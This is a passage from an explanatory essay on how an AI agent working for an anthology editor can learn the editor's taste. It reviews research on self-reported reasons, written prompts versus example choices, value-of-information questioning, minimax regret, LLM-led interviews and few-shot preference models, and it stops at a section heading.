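The experts may not be responsible for all of this gap. The engineers had to turn the descriptions into formulas, and they decided themselves to give the main symptoms 80% of the weight. Marion Edwards, whose analysis Bloedorn (1992) reported in *Soybean data explanation*, could not reproduce the results for the stated rules from the public data, which differed from the original data. Edwards also found that the stated rule for one root disease required low rainfall, although all ten public cases of it had high rainfall. Either a pathologist or an engineer could have made that mistake, and an agent can make the same kind of mistake when it writes down an editor's rules.

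### Reasons that don't explain the choice

People sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, so an agent that asks for reasons instead of rules may be misled. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

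Giving reasons for a preference may also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than students who did not. Their explanation, as summarised in JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, is that looking for reasons probably drew the students' attention to noticeable but irrelevant features. An editor who has to justify liking an essay might likewise mention its subject, because subjects are easy to name, and then start choosing essays by subject.

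The study was small, and its standard was expert opinion. When the principal's own taste is the standard, moving away from the experts isn't necessarily a mistake. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a changed attitude isn't proof of harm and could even be better informed, though they still expect it can have bad consequences. Even a harmless change is a problem for the agent if it is temporary, because the editor may describe one taste in an interview and judge the finished book by another.

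Studies of choice blindness ask people to explain choices they did not make. In the first, published in 2005, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the faces, and asked for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and Tärning, 2010) repeated the test with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

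Wu tried it on the kind of comparison that developers use to train AI models. Fifty people each compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. In four of each person's trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants didn't notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

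These results overstate how little people know about their own preferences. Wu's participants saw only one response on the second page, so they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had not objected to any swap when it happened described the trick afterwards. Strong preferences are also harder to change. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) joke that no psychologist's trick could make anyone prefer death to cake. An editor would probably notice the wrong essay in the book but might not notice that the agent had mixed up two drafts of a headnote.

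After such a mix-up, people's later choices tend to follow the choice they wrongly believe they made, as Wu notes from earlier studies. If an agent records an answer incorrectly and asks about it a week later, the principal could sincerely explain a preference they never had, and could then come to hold it. The agent should ask for reasons when the principal chooses, with both options still in view.

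### How well people know their own weights

People do much better when they report how much each feature mattered to them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films described by nine features, and then state how much weight they had given each feature. Each person's stated weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices, at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

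If the features are unrelated, two sets of weights that correlate at 0.80 put roughly 80% of pairs in the same order, and two sets that correlate at 0.57 do so for roughly 70%. So if the editor is as self-aware as these participants, the agent can get a useful first estimate of the editor's weights by asking for it.

Most earlier studies had found a weaker match between stated and fitted weights. Morris and colleagues think those studies were unfair to their participants because they assumed everyone adds up all the features. Only 40% of the new participants did so. The rest used shortcuts, such as choosing by the most important feature alone. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without these people, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

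The participants also knew more than their choices revealed to others. Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer who was paid for accuracy, but the observers estimated the weights less accurately than the participants did. The result also surprised specialists, 147 of whom had predicted, on average, a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

The conditions favoured accurate answers, however, because the experimenters had named the features, told participants to notice how they were choosing, and asked about the weights straight afterwards. An editor reading a whole essay has no list of nine scores to recall. The weaker result for films may be the better guide, since films are closer to essays than homes are. Individual accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were not reliably more accurate. The agent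 should therefore check that the editor's stated weights predict a few of their choices before relying on those weights.

### A written prompt against thirteen choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a person should instruct an AI agent in words or by example. The 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for known departures from standard economic theory. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. They could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agent.

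One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's 13 earlier choices, and another received the written prompt. Participants had reason to take both tasks seriously because their bonus could depend on either agent's decisions.

| What the agent had to go on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| Two hard choices, or two that tested for departures from theory | about 71% |
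| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%. The prompt raised this to 71%, and the choices raised it to 74%, a gain one and a half times as large. A prompt of average length (239 characters) can hold far more than two bits of information, but people's prompts helped the agent no more than two well-chosen answers did.

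Claude's prompts suggest that the participants' preferences could be put into words. Claude had the same choices and writing instructions as the participants, and its prompts worked about as well as the choices themselves. Its prompts were more than six times as long as the participants'. Claude wrote more about "expected value", while the participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. GPT-5.4 wrote less effective prompts than Claude. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it matched 71% of choices using its own prompts and 74% using Claude's.

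Choices worked better than the prompt for 46% of participants, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the rest tied. The gap was larger for people whose choices departed more often from standard theory. Under that theory, someone who prefers a sure prize to a gamble should still prefer it when the chances of winning either one shrink by the same factor, but many people switch. Each such departure lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 for choices. For people with no such departures, prompts and choices did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that less standard preferences have more parts to explain in a prompt, while a choice combines all the parts without the person having to name them.

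Participants could not tell which channel suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance. The agent shouldn't leave the editor to pick the channel, since it can easily test both on a few choices it has set aside.

Lotteries are an imperfect stand-in for taste. A lottery consists only of prizes and probabilities, so the agent sees everything the person sees, and a model with a single number for each person's attitude to risk matched 75% of the choices. An editor's taste probably has at least six weights, and some of the features it depends on may be missing from the agent's list, so two choices would reveal much less about it than about a person's attitude to risk.

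The test also favoured choices over written principles, because many of the later lotteries were slightly altered versions of the earlier ones. The agent in the anthology has to apply what it learns from essays to footnotes and jacket copy, and a written principle might carry over better than an old choice. The participants were also members of the public writing briefly about an unfamiliar subject, whereas editors explain their judgements to writers for a living. The experiment shows that people can leave out much of what an agent needs even when they have their own choices in front of them and money at stake, but it doesn't show that an editor's instructions would be only as informative as two answers.

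### When there is nothing yet to state

Sometimes a person can't describe a preference because they don't yet know enough to have one. This is a simpler problem than the constructed preferences that psychologists study. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker buying boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so can't say how much they want.

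Their model of such users, CoPref, uses three categories from economics. A person can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see options before they know what they like about an experience feature, such as a neckline. They need an explanation before they can form a view on a credence feature, such as the choice between two technical fabrics. The same feature can fall into different categories for different people, depending on what they know.

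In a small study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Examples led to a stated preference 85% of the time and explanations 75% of the time. But any written preference counted as a success, so these rates may include people who answered just to be cooperative.

The team then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an AI agent has up to five turns of conversation with a simulated shopper before recommending five items. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it knew all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. The highest success rate among the five models was 56% for clothes, 46% for films and 20% for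 books.

The models were fairly good at searching, but they taught the shoppers too little. They asked many questions and showed examples, but never explained a technical feature without being asked. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of its examples with complete descriptions, the model's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

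CoShop probably overstates how often people need teaching. It sorts features by purchase histories, and features that are rare in the catalogue can be classed as credence features. As a result, all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about a book's author. Each shopper also had a fixed target from the start, whereas a real person might come to want different things depending on how the agent explained the options.

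An editor who knows essays well may know little about typefaces or reprint licences. The agent can show the editor two sample pages before asking about type. It should explain that a print-only licence would keep the essay out of the e-book, then ask whether such a licence is acceptable.

### What to say and what to show

Words work best for constraints and exclusions. "No extracts from novels" can settle hundreds of decisions at once, and "never include plagiarised work" covers a case so rare that thirty comparisons would probably miss it. A limit on the whole book, such as two essays per writer, would also be hard to infer from choices between single essays. Instructions usually fail by leaving something out. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. An agent can look for such gaps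 early by showing the editor an essay that follows every instruction and asking what is wrong with it.

Reasons are also worth asking for, even though people sometimes invent them, because they can reveal what past choices can't. For example, the editor may have cut slow openings only to save space in a magazine. The agent can check a reason by using it to predict the editor's next choice. If the editor says they chose an essay for its argument, the agent can offer a pair in which the better-argued essay has duller prose and see whether the editor still picks it.

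Examples are better than descriptions at showing how much of one quality the editor would give up for another, and where a vague word such as "slow" begins to apply. They can also convey qualities that the editor recognises but has no name for. A few pairs of headnotes will probably teach the agent more about what this editor means by "plain" than a paragraph defining it, if the agent can see how the headnotes in each pair differ.

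The agent should collect both instructions and past choices, because they lead to different mistakes. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent given the prompt and an agent given the choices disagreed on 25% of the new lotteries. Since their match rates were only three points apart, the choices must have been right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements and the prompt in about 11. An agent that always knew which to follow would have matched about 85% of the new choices, although some of that gain would be luck. Neither model had a reliable way to decide. Given both kinds of information, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of conflicts, even though the choices were slightly more often right, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. When the editor's instructions and past choices point to different essays, asking the editor is a good use of one of the agent's thirty questions.

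## Choosing the questions that tell the agent most

To decide whether a question is a good use of the editor's time, the agent can estimate how much better its choices would be with the answer than without it. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information:

V(q) = Σ P(r) × max E[U(d) | r] − max E[U(d)]

Here q is the question, r is a possible answer with probability P(r), d is a choice the agent could make, and E[U(d)] is the utility the agent expects the editor to get from that choice. The sum runs over all possible answers, and each max picks the choice with the highest expected utility. If the agent would make the same choice whatever the editor said, the question has a value of zero.

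The most informative question may not be the most useful one. Suppose the agent thinks the editor is equally likely to want footnotes or endnotes, and 80% likely to want a book that argues a case rather than one that shows a range of views. The right notes are worth 1 point to the editor and the right plan is worth 50. Without asking, the agent plans a book that argues a case, guesses at the notes, and expects 0.8 × 50 + 0.5 × 1, or 40.5 points. Asking about the notes provides one bit of information and raises the expected total by half a point, to 41. Asking about the plan provides only 0.72 bits, because the agent could already make a good guess, but raises the total by 10 points, to 50.5.

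An agent that ignored the stakes would ask about the notes because it would be maximising information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about the editor's taste. Information gain equals the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if it knew the editor's taste exactly. If the agent already knows that the editor likes two essays equally, it gains nothing by asking which is better, because the editor's choice would be random. An agent that maximises information gain stops asking when no question would reduce its uncertainty by much, even if the remaining uncertainty could spoil the book.

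Information gain is practical because the agent can estimate it without knowing how it will use the answers. An agent starting a six-month job can't list 2,000 future decisions and put a value on each. But it can usually tell which few matter most, and for those it should estimate the value of the answer.

### Asking, updating and stopping

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes an agent that uses the value of information to choose its questions one at a time. The agent starts with a prior over the person's possible utility functions and works out the best choice given that prior. If it expects to lose little by making that choice now, it stops asking. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its beliefs and repeats the process.

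Suppose the agent thinks the editor cares most about argument (50% likely), prose (30%) or fresh voices (20%). A book chosen for the quality the editor cares most about is worth 100 points, and any other book is worth nothing. The agent can show the editor two essays that differ in two of these qualities and match on the third. The editor picks at random if the essays match on the quality they care most about, and otherwise has an 80% chance of picking the essay that is better on it.

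| Qualities on which the essays differ | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and prose | 0.21 bits | 14 points |
| Argument and fresh voices | 0.17 bits | 6 points |
| Prose and fresh voices | 0.14 bits | 0 points |

Asking the editor to compare prose with fresh voices is worth nothing at first, because the agent would still choose by argument after either answer. So the agent asks them to compare argument with prose. If the editor picks the better-written essay, the probability that they care most about prose rises to 55%, and the probabilities for argument and fresh voices fall to 23% each. Comparing prose with fresh voices is now worth 7 points, as much as any other question. If the editor picks the better-written essay again, the probability for prose rises to 73%, and the best single question left is worth only 0.6 points. If the effort of answering a question is equivalent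 to losing 2 points, the agent stops asking.

The agent should have kept asking. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that an agent that values questions one at a time can miss a sequence worth asking. In the example, one more answer in favour of argument would leave argument and prose almost level, so it would hardly affect the choice, but two would show that the agent had probably been wrong. If the agent asks the editor to compare argument with prose once more, and repeats the question only if the editor favours argument, it asks 1.3 questions on average and gains 9 points.

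Boutilier therefore treats the whole conversation as one planning problem, in which each question is a burden and answers may be wrong. Boutilier approximates the solution because the possible tastes form a continuous space, which makes the problem too hard to solve exactly. A simpler remedy is to look a few questions ahead, as in the example.

Chajewska and colleagues tested their loop on decisions about prenatal tests, which can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. Their model has 108 possible outcomes, and women differ in how much they mind each one. An earlier study had recorded the utilities of 51 pregnant women. They built a prior from the utilities of four-fifths of these women and used those of the rest to answer the questions. Each question offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst ones.

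With a loose stopping threshold, the loop took an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations fell short of the best ones by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average shortfall to 0.015 or less. The longest interview had 16 questions. Interviews with real women would probably take longer, since these answers all came from recorded utilities and never contradicted one another.

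The agent needed so few questions because most of what it didn't know had no effect on the decision. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the outcomes' utilities are independent, the most valuable odds to ask about are always those at which two plans would be equally good, because the answer can then change which plan the agent chooses. Similarly, an agent filling an anthology can ask whether an essay is better than the one it would replace, rather than how good it is.

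### Guarding against the worst loss

This loop depends on having a sound prior, which the agent may lack if the editor is unlike any it knows about. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, replace probabilities with ranges. For each choice x, the agent works out the most the editor could lose by it compared with any alternative x′, if the utility function u can be anything within the known ranges:

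maximum regret of x = max [u(x′) − u(x)]

The agent makes the choice with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret, and asks questions until that figure is acceptably low.

Suppose three essays compete for the last place in the anthology. The agent knows that essay A is worth between 60 and 70 points to the editor, B between 45 and 80, and C between 0 and 50. If it picks A, the editor loses at most 20 points, when A is worth 60 and B is worth 80. The editor could lose up to 25 points if it picks B and up to 80 if it picks C, so A is the safest choice for now.

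To lower its maximum regret, the agent should ask whether B is worth more than 62.5, the middle of B's range. If the editor says no, the maximum regret of picking A falls to 2.5. If the editor says yes, the agent switches to B, with a maximum regret of 7.5. An agent that wanted to reduce its overall uncertainty would ask about C, which has the widest range, but no answer about C would lower the maximum regret because C can't be the best essay.

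Halving the widest range has the best theoretical guarantees, but when Boutilier and colleagues tested strategies of both kinds, one that concentrated on the utilities relevant to the current best choice worked much better.

Minimax regret is a cautious rule, because a very unlikely taste counts for as much as a common one. An agent with a good prior would waste questions on ruling out unlikely tastes if it used this rule. The rule makes more sense for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious for the editor, such as signing a contract that the publisher can't cancel.

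### Comparisons and ratings

So far the agent has mostly asked for comparisons, but it could also ask the editor to rate each essay. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. In each category, five experts judged 50 paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and compared half of all possible pairs.

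The experts agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. These figures correspond to average correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62 between two experts' rankings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective aspects, such as artistic conception. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgements, so it was not only a result of each expert making 612 comparisons per aspect but giving only 50 ratings.

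This evidence is about agreement between experts, so it doesn't prove that one editor would be more consistent when comparing. But one likely cause would also affect a single editor. A five-point scale forces many of the 50 paintings into ties, and small changes of mind then move a painting a whole point.

Comparisons can't show whether an essay is good enough, because an editor may prefer A to B and think that neither deserves a place. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to put the paintings in order and set the scale with ratings that the experts agreed on. An agent could rank the essays from comparisons and then ask the editor how far down the list they would go.

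### Interviews led by a language model

Comparisons and ratings restrict the editor to options the agent has thought of, whereas an interview lets the editor bring up something new. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their judgements of new cases, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

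Participants judged cases from three areas: which of 16 news articles they would like, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 email addresses were valid. Some of the 388 participants answered open questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples that GPT-4 made up. Others wrote a description of their preferences without an interview, and in the news area another group labelled real articles.

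Li and colleagues measured how much each method raised the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual judgements, giving more credit to methods that raised it quickly. Open questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the moral cases. For articles, open questions also did better than labelled examples. Participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and found yes-or-no questions and examples easier. They also said the interviews brought up considerations they had not anticipated. This may explain much of the advantage over written descriptions, since the written prompts in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment also left out a great deal.

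The evidence is limited because only 20 to 30 people tried each method in each area. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask questions that were informative and easy to answer, but it did not calculate the value of each question. An agent could combine the two approaches by asking open questions to discover which features the editor cares about, then using chosen comparisons to find out how much each feature matters.

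### Comparing stretches of work

An agent can also ask the editor to compare two stretches of work, such as two versions of the book's first section. The editor might judge the results so far or the decisions behind them, and the agent can misread the answer if it assumes the wrong one.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this ambiguity with a simple game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Participants learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short routes. One route might collect a coin while heading away from the goal, and another might head straight for the goal without reaching it. The route with the coin has the better score so far, but the other departs less from the best possible course.

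Without special instructions, participants tended to judge routes by how far they departed from the best course. Methods that learn from such comparisons, including those that Dorsa Sadigh, Erdem Bıyık and their colleagues developed, all have to assume some rule for how people judge. Most assume that people judge by the results so far. If a participant prefers the direct route, an agent that assumes the wrong rule might conclude that they dislike coins.

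Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers into line with a chosen rule:

- Showing participants each route's score, or how far it departed from the best course, moved their answers towards whichever figure they saw. About 40 people took part in each group.
- Teaching participants to calculate one of the figures had a similar effect, with 10 people in each group. When they moved to a new game, the lesson about scores carried over but the harder lesson about the best course did not, and people who had learned the harder lesson found it more difficult to concentrate.
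- Changing the question had a smaller effect, with nine people in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards results so far, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no clear difference.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the team asked another group which path they would prefer to start with. The team wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up, but the question led them to judge the quality of the decisions instead.

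Of two half-finished sections, one may contain better essays while the other could lead to a better book. The agent could ask the editor which essays are better and, separately, which section they would rather build on.

### Learning to ask through practice

An assistant can also learn to ask good questions by trial and error. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small language model to ask clarifying questions about image requests. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user, another language model that had the full description, and then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. The number of questions was fixed, so the assistant could improve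 only by making better use of them.

When the assistant had one question for each missing detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. Without any questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better. When it could decide for itself when to stop, it usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

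The team then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Half the sessions used the trained assistant and half used the original model.

| Average per session | Original model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
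| Time taken | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to a full description of the photograph | 0.018 | 0.035 |

The trained assistant's gain was twice as large, though both gains were small on a scale where identical texts score 1. The trained assistant asked fewer but longer questions, and people gave longer answers.

The participants had a picture to match, so the study doesn't test taste. The reward also counted all missing details equally, so the assistant learned to recover information regardless of the picture's purpose. M R and colleagues note that in a picture of a family at breakfast, the details of the table matter more than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. An agent trained this way might ask the editor many efficient questions about footnotes even when other details matter more.

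In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) judge questions by their effect on what the agent does. Their agent makes breakfast in a text-based kitchen for simulated people with particular habits, such as pouring the cereal before the milk. During training, a second model that knows these habits shows what it would do at each step, and the agent suggests a question that might have helped it predict that action. The question becomes a training example only if it makes the agent noticeably more likely to predict the action correctly. With new simulated people, the trained agent satisfied preferences at a rate 8.6% higher than the original model did.

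### Answers that pay off later

The image assistant treats each request as a separate job, but an agent that works for the same person for months can use an answer many times. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which asking about a traveller's seat preference places a one-time burden of 0.15 on the traveller, and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, even though the answer is worth 0.20 over four flights, more than the burden of asking. The value of asking is therefore the expected gain summed over all later tasks, minus the one-time burden on the person.

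To test this idea, Wang and colleagues built ActiveWebPref, a benchmark of simulated users who each give an agent up to 20 tasks, such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and scheduling meetings. Each user has 27 attributes, and the agent starts out not knowing roughly half of them. The benchmark can calculate exactly how well a result suits the user. Of the unknown preferences that were worth asking about and not too burdensome to ask about, 34% were worth it only because the agent could reuse the answer. An agent that valued questions by their use in the current task learned 5% of these preferences, while one that valued them by their use in later tasks learned 80%.

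The effect on overall results was much smaller. The table shows average scores over 10 tasks, each worth up to 1 point, after subtracting penalties for asking questions.

| What the agent asked about | Questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Everything it didn't know | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Whatever a language model thought most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Preferences that would pay off in the current task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
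| Preferences that would pay off over later tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| The best choice, given the answers and tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.06 |

The advantage of looking ahead was only 0.09 points over 10 tasks, which could be chance. Over 20 tasks, it was a more reliable 0.26 points among users who had preferences worth asking about only if the answers were reused. Looking ahead also led the agent to ask too many questions. The agent that knew the answers and tasks in advance asked about only 45% of these preferences.

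Choosing questions by a language model's sense of what was important worked worse than asking nothing, partly because the model asked about every attribute that the benchmark's designers had made irrelevant. The model was small, and a stronger one might choose better. Still, the result suggests that an agent should estimate how much each answer would change its work before it interrupts the editor.

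Reuse probably matters more for an anthology than for 20 errands. Suppose asking how much a headnote should explain improves each headnote by half a point, and asking which of one writer's essays to take improves that choice by 5 points. Over 40 headnotes, the first question adds 20 points, compared with 5 for the second. The agent doesn't need a sophisticated forecast to work this out, because it knows how many headnotes the book will have. In ActiveWebPref, too, assuming that all kinds of task were equally likely worked just as well as a forecast.

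### How well-chosen questions go wrong

An agent uses its current beliefs both to choose questions and to interpret the answers, so a mistaken belief can survive a long interview. If the agent thinks only argument and prose matter, it will choose pairs of essays that differ in those qualities and are otherwise as similar as possible. It may then never show the editor a pair that would reveal a dislike of reprinted essays. The agent may also stop too early, because it uses the same beliefs to estimate how much the editor would lose if it stopped asking. To guard against this, it could pick a few of its thirty comparisons at random and check whether it predicts those answers as well as it expects to.

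The agent may also choose questions that are too hard for the editor to answer reliably. In the earlier example, comparing argument with prose was worth 14 points if the editor's answers were right 80% of the time. If the two essays are so close that the answers are right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the agent should keep choosing by argument whatever the editor says. An agent that still assumed 80% would switch to prose when the editor picked the better-written essay, and would average 48 points, less than the 50 it could have expected without asking.

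In the prenatal study, the questions got harder as the interview went on. The probability in the first question was 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent. By the third question, the distance was 0.13. Chajewska and colleagues suggest counting a question's difficulty against it when choosing what to ask. Boutilier's method allows for wrong answers but assumes the same error rate however close the options are, so it would still overvalue the hardest questions.

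Developers who test with simulated users can miss these problems. The users in ActiveWebPref always give the same answer to the same question, and those in ADAPT follow fixed lists of preferences. A real editor would be less consistent and so would have to answer more questions.

Simulated users can also stop at unrealistic points. M R and colleagues trained one version of their assistant with impatient simulated users, choosing each user's stopping point at random before the conversation. This version did no better with other impatient simulated users than the version trained with patient ones. Real participants stopped sooner when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had explained enough. An editor who agrees to answer thirty questions may also stop after ten, either because the questions are poor or because they are good enough to convince the editor that the agent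 has understood.

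## Learning one person's taste from a few examples

Even if the editor answers all thirty questions, the agent will have very little data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only on one simulated user's choices between AI responses needed over 500 comparisons to predict that user's choices with full accuracy. The paper's own method, PReF, needed roughly 20, because it had already learned from other people how tastes tend to vary and only had to find out where the new person fits.

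### Shared dimensions and personal weights

PReF describes each person's taste as a weighted sum, like the ones psychologists fit to clinicians' judgements, but nobody has to choose the features. The utility of text y for person i is

u_i(y) = λ_i1 φ_1(y) + λ_i2 φ_2(y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(y)

Each φ is a score of the text that is the same for everyone, and each λ is the weight person i gives that score. The method learns both from a table of many people's choices between the same pairs of texts. Researchers call this reward factorisation, because "reward" is their word for utility and the method splits one large table into two small ones, one of the texts' scores and one of the people's weights.

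Suppose three editors have judged the same four pairs of essays often enough to reveal each editor's utility gap for each pair (the first essay's utility minus the second's).

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Editor B | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Editor C | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In every row, the gap on pair 3 is half the gap on pair 1 minus half the gap on pair 2, and the gap on pair 4 is half their sum. Two dimensions therefore account for the whole table. The essays in pair 1 differ only on the first dimension and those in pair 2 only on the second, so editor A has weights of 1 and 0, B has 0 and 1, and C has 1 and 0.5. If a new editor has gaps of −1 and 2 on the first two pairs, the agent can calculate a gap of −1.5 on pair 3, which means the editor will pick the first essay about 18% of the time under the Bradley-Terry rule. In practice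 the agent sees choices instead of gaps, so it needs several answers to estimate each weight.

Shenfeld and colleagues start with a standard technique for approximating a large table with a few columns, then adjust the scores and weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They also train a neural network to score new texts, since the table covers only old ones. For a new person, the method keeps the scores fixed and fits only the weights. Answers to 15 well-chosen questions were as useful as answers to more than 40 random ones.

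The dimensions have no names, and different sets of dimensions can give identical predictions. The team gave GPT-4 the texts at either end of each main dimension, and it generated labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". An agent could use these labels to check its understanding with the editor, but they are guesses. With 40 answers per person, using more than six dimensions helped little. This agrees with the earlier estimate of about six features for one kind of decision, although the people in this test were simulated.

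*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula, but its weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each person is a blend of a few typical tastes. If every typical taste favours long essays, no blend can represent someone who prefers short ones. PReF can reverse a dimension by giving it a negative weight. But if nobody in the original data cared about reprints, neither method could learn that this editor does, however many questions the agent asked.

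### Methods that read the examples

A simpler approach is to put the person's past choices in a language model's prompt and have the model predict the next one. This requires no training, but the model has to infer the person's taste again for every decision. Other methods store the preferences they infer as text. SynthesizeMe uses a language model to suggest explanations for the choices, combines them into a description of the person, and keeps the most informative examples alongside it. CIPHER, designed for people who edit an agent's drafts, infers a preference from each edit, stores it as a note, and retrieves the relevant notes for later drafts.

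In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) present CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into numbered rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". CLIPR keeps a revision to the rules only if it does at least as well on decisions the user has already judged. They tested it on three sets of requests where several actions could satisfy each request but the user preferred one action.

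| What the model had to go on | Kitchen tasks (AmbiK) | Housekeep | Mobile manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 50% | 28% | 31% |
| Examples with answers in the prompt | 83% | 38% | 27% |
| CIPHER's notes (better version) | 73% | 44% | 58% |
| CLIPR's rules | 83% | 48% | 67% |

Examples in the prompt worked as well as written rules for one set, but no better than having no examples for another. An agent therefore shouldn't assume a language model will find the pattern in the editor's past choices. Written rules also have the advantage that the editor can read and correct them.

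A third group of methods trains a model in advance to learn from a few examples. VPL (variational preference learning) uses one network to turn a person's choices into a list of numbers and another to score texts using those numbers. It adds noise to the numbers during training so that the model also makes sensible predictions for people unlike those it has seen. FSPO (few-shot preference optimisation) leaves the examples in the prompt and uses synthetic preference data to train the language model itself to make better use of them.

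*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines training with written descriptions. From three of a person's past choices, the model generates a description of the person and weighted criteria for the current request. When one user asked for music recommendations, the model assigned 10 points out of 100 to creativity and depth. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it dropped that criterion and assigned 15 points to philosophical engagement. This would suit an editor who needs different weights for essays and headnotes, provided the model predicts those differences correctly.

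### What each answer adds

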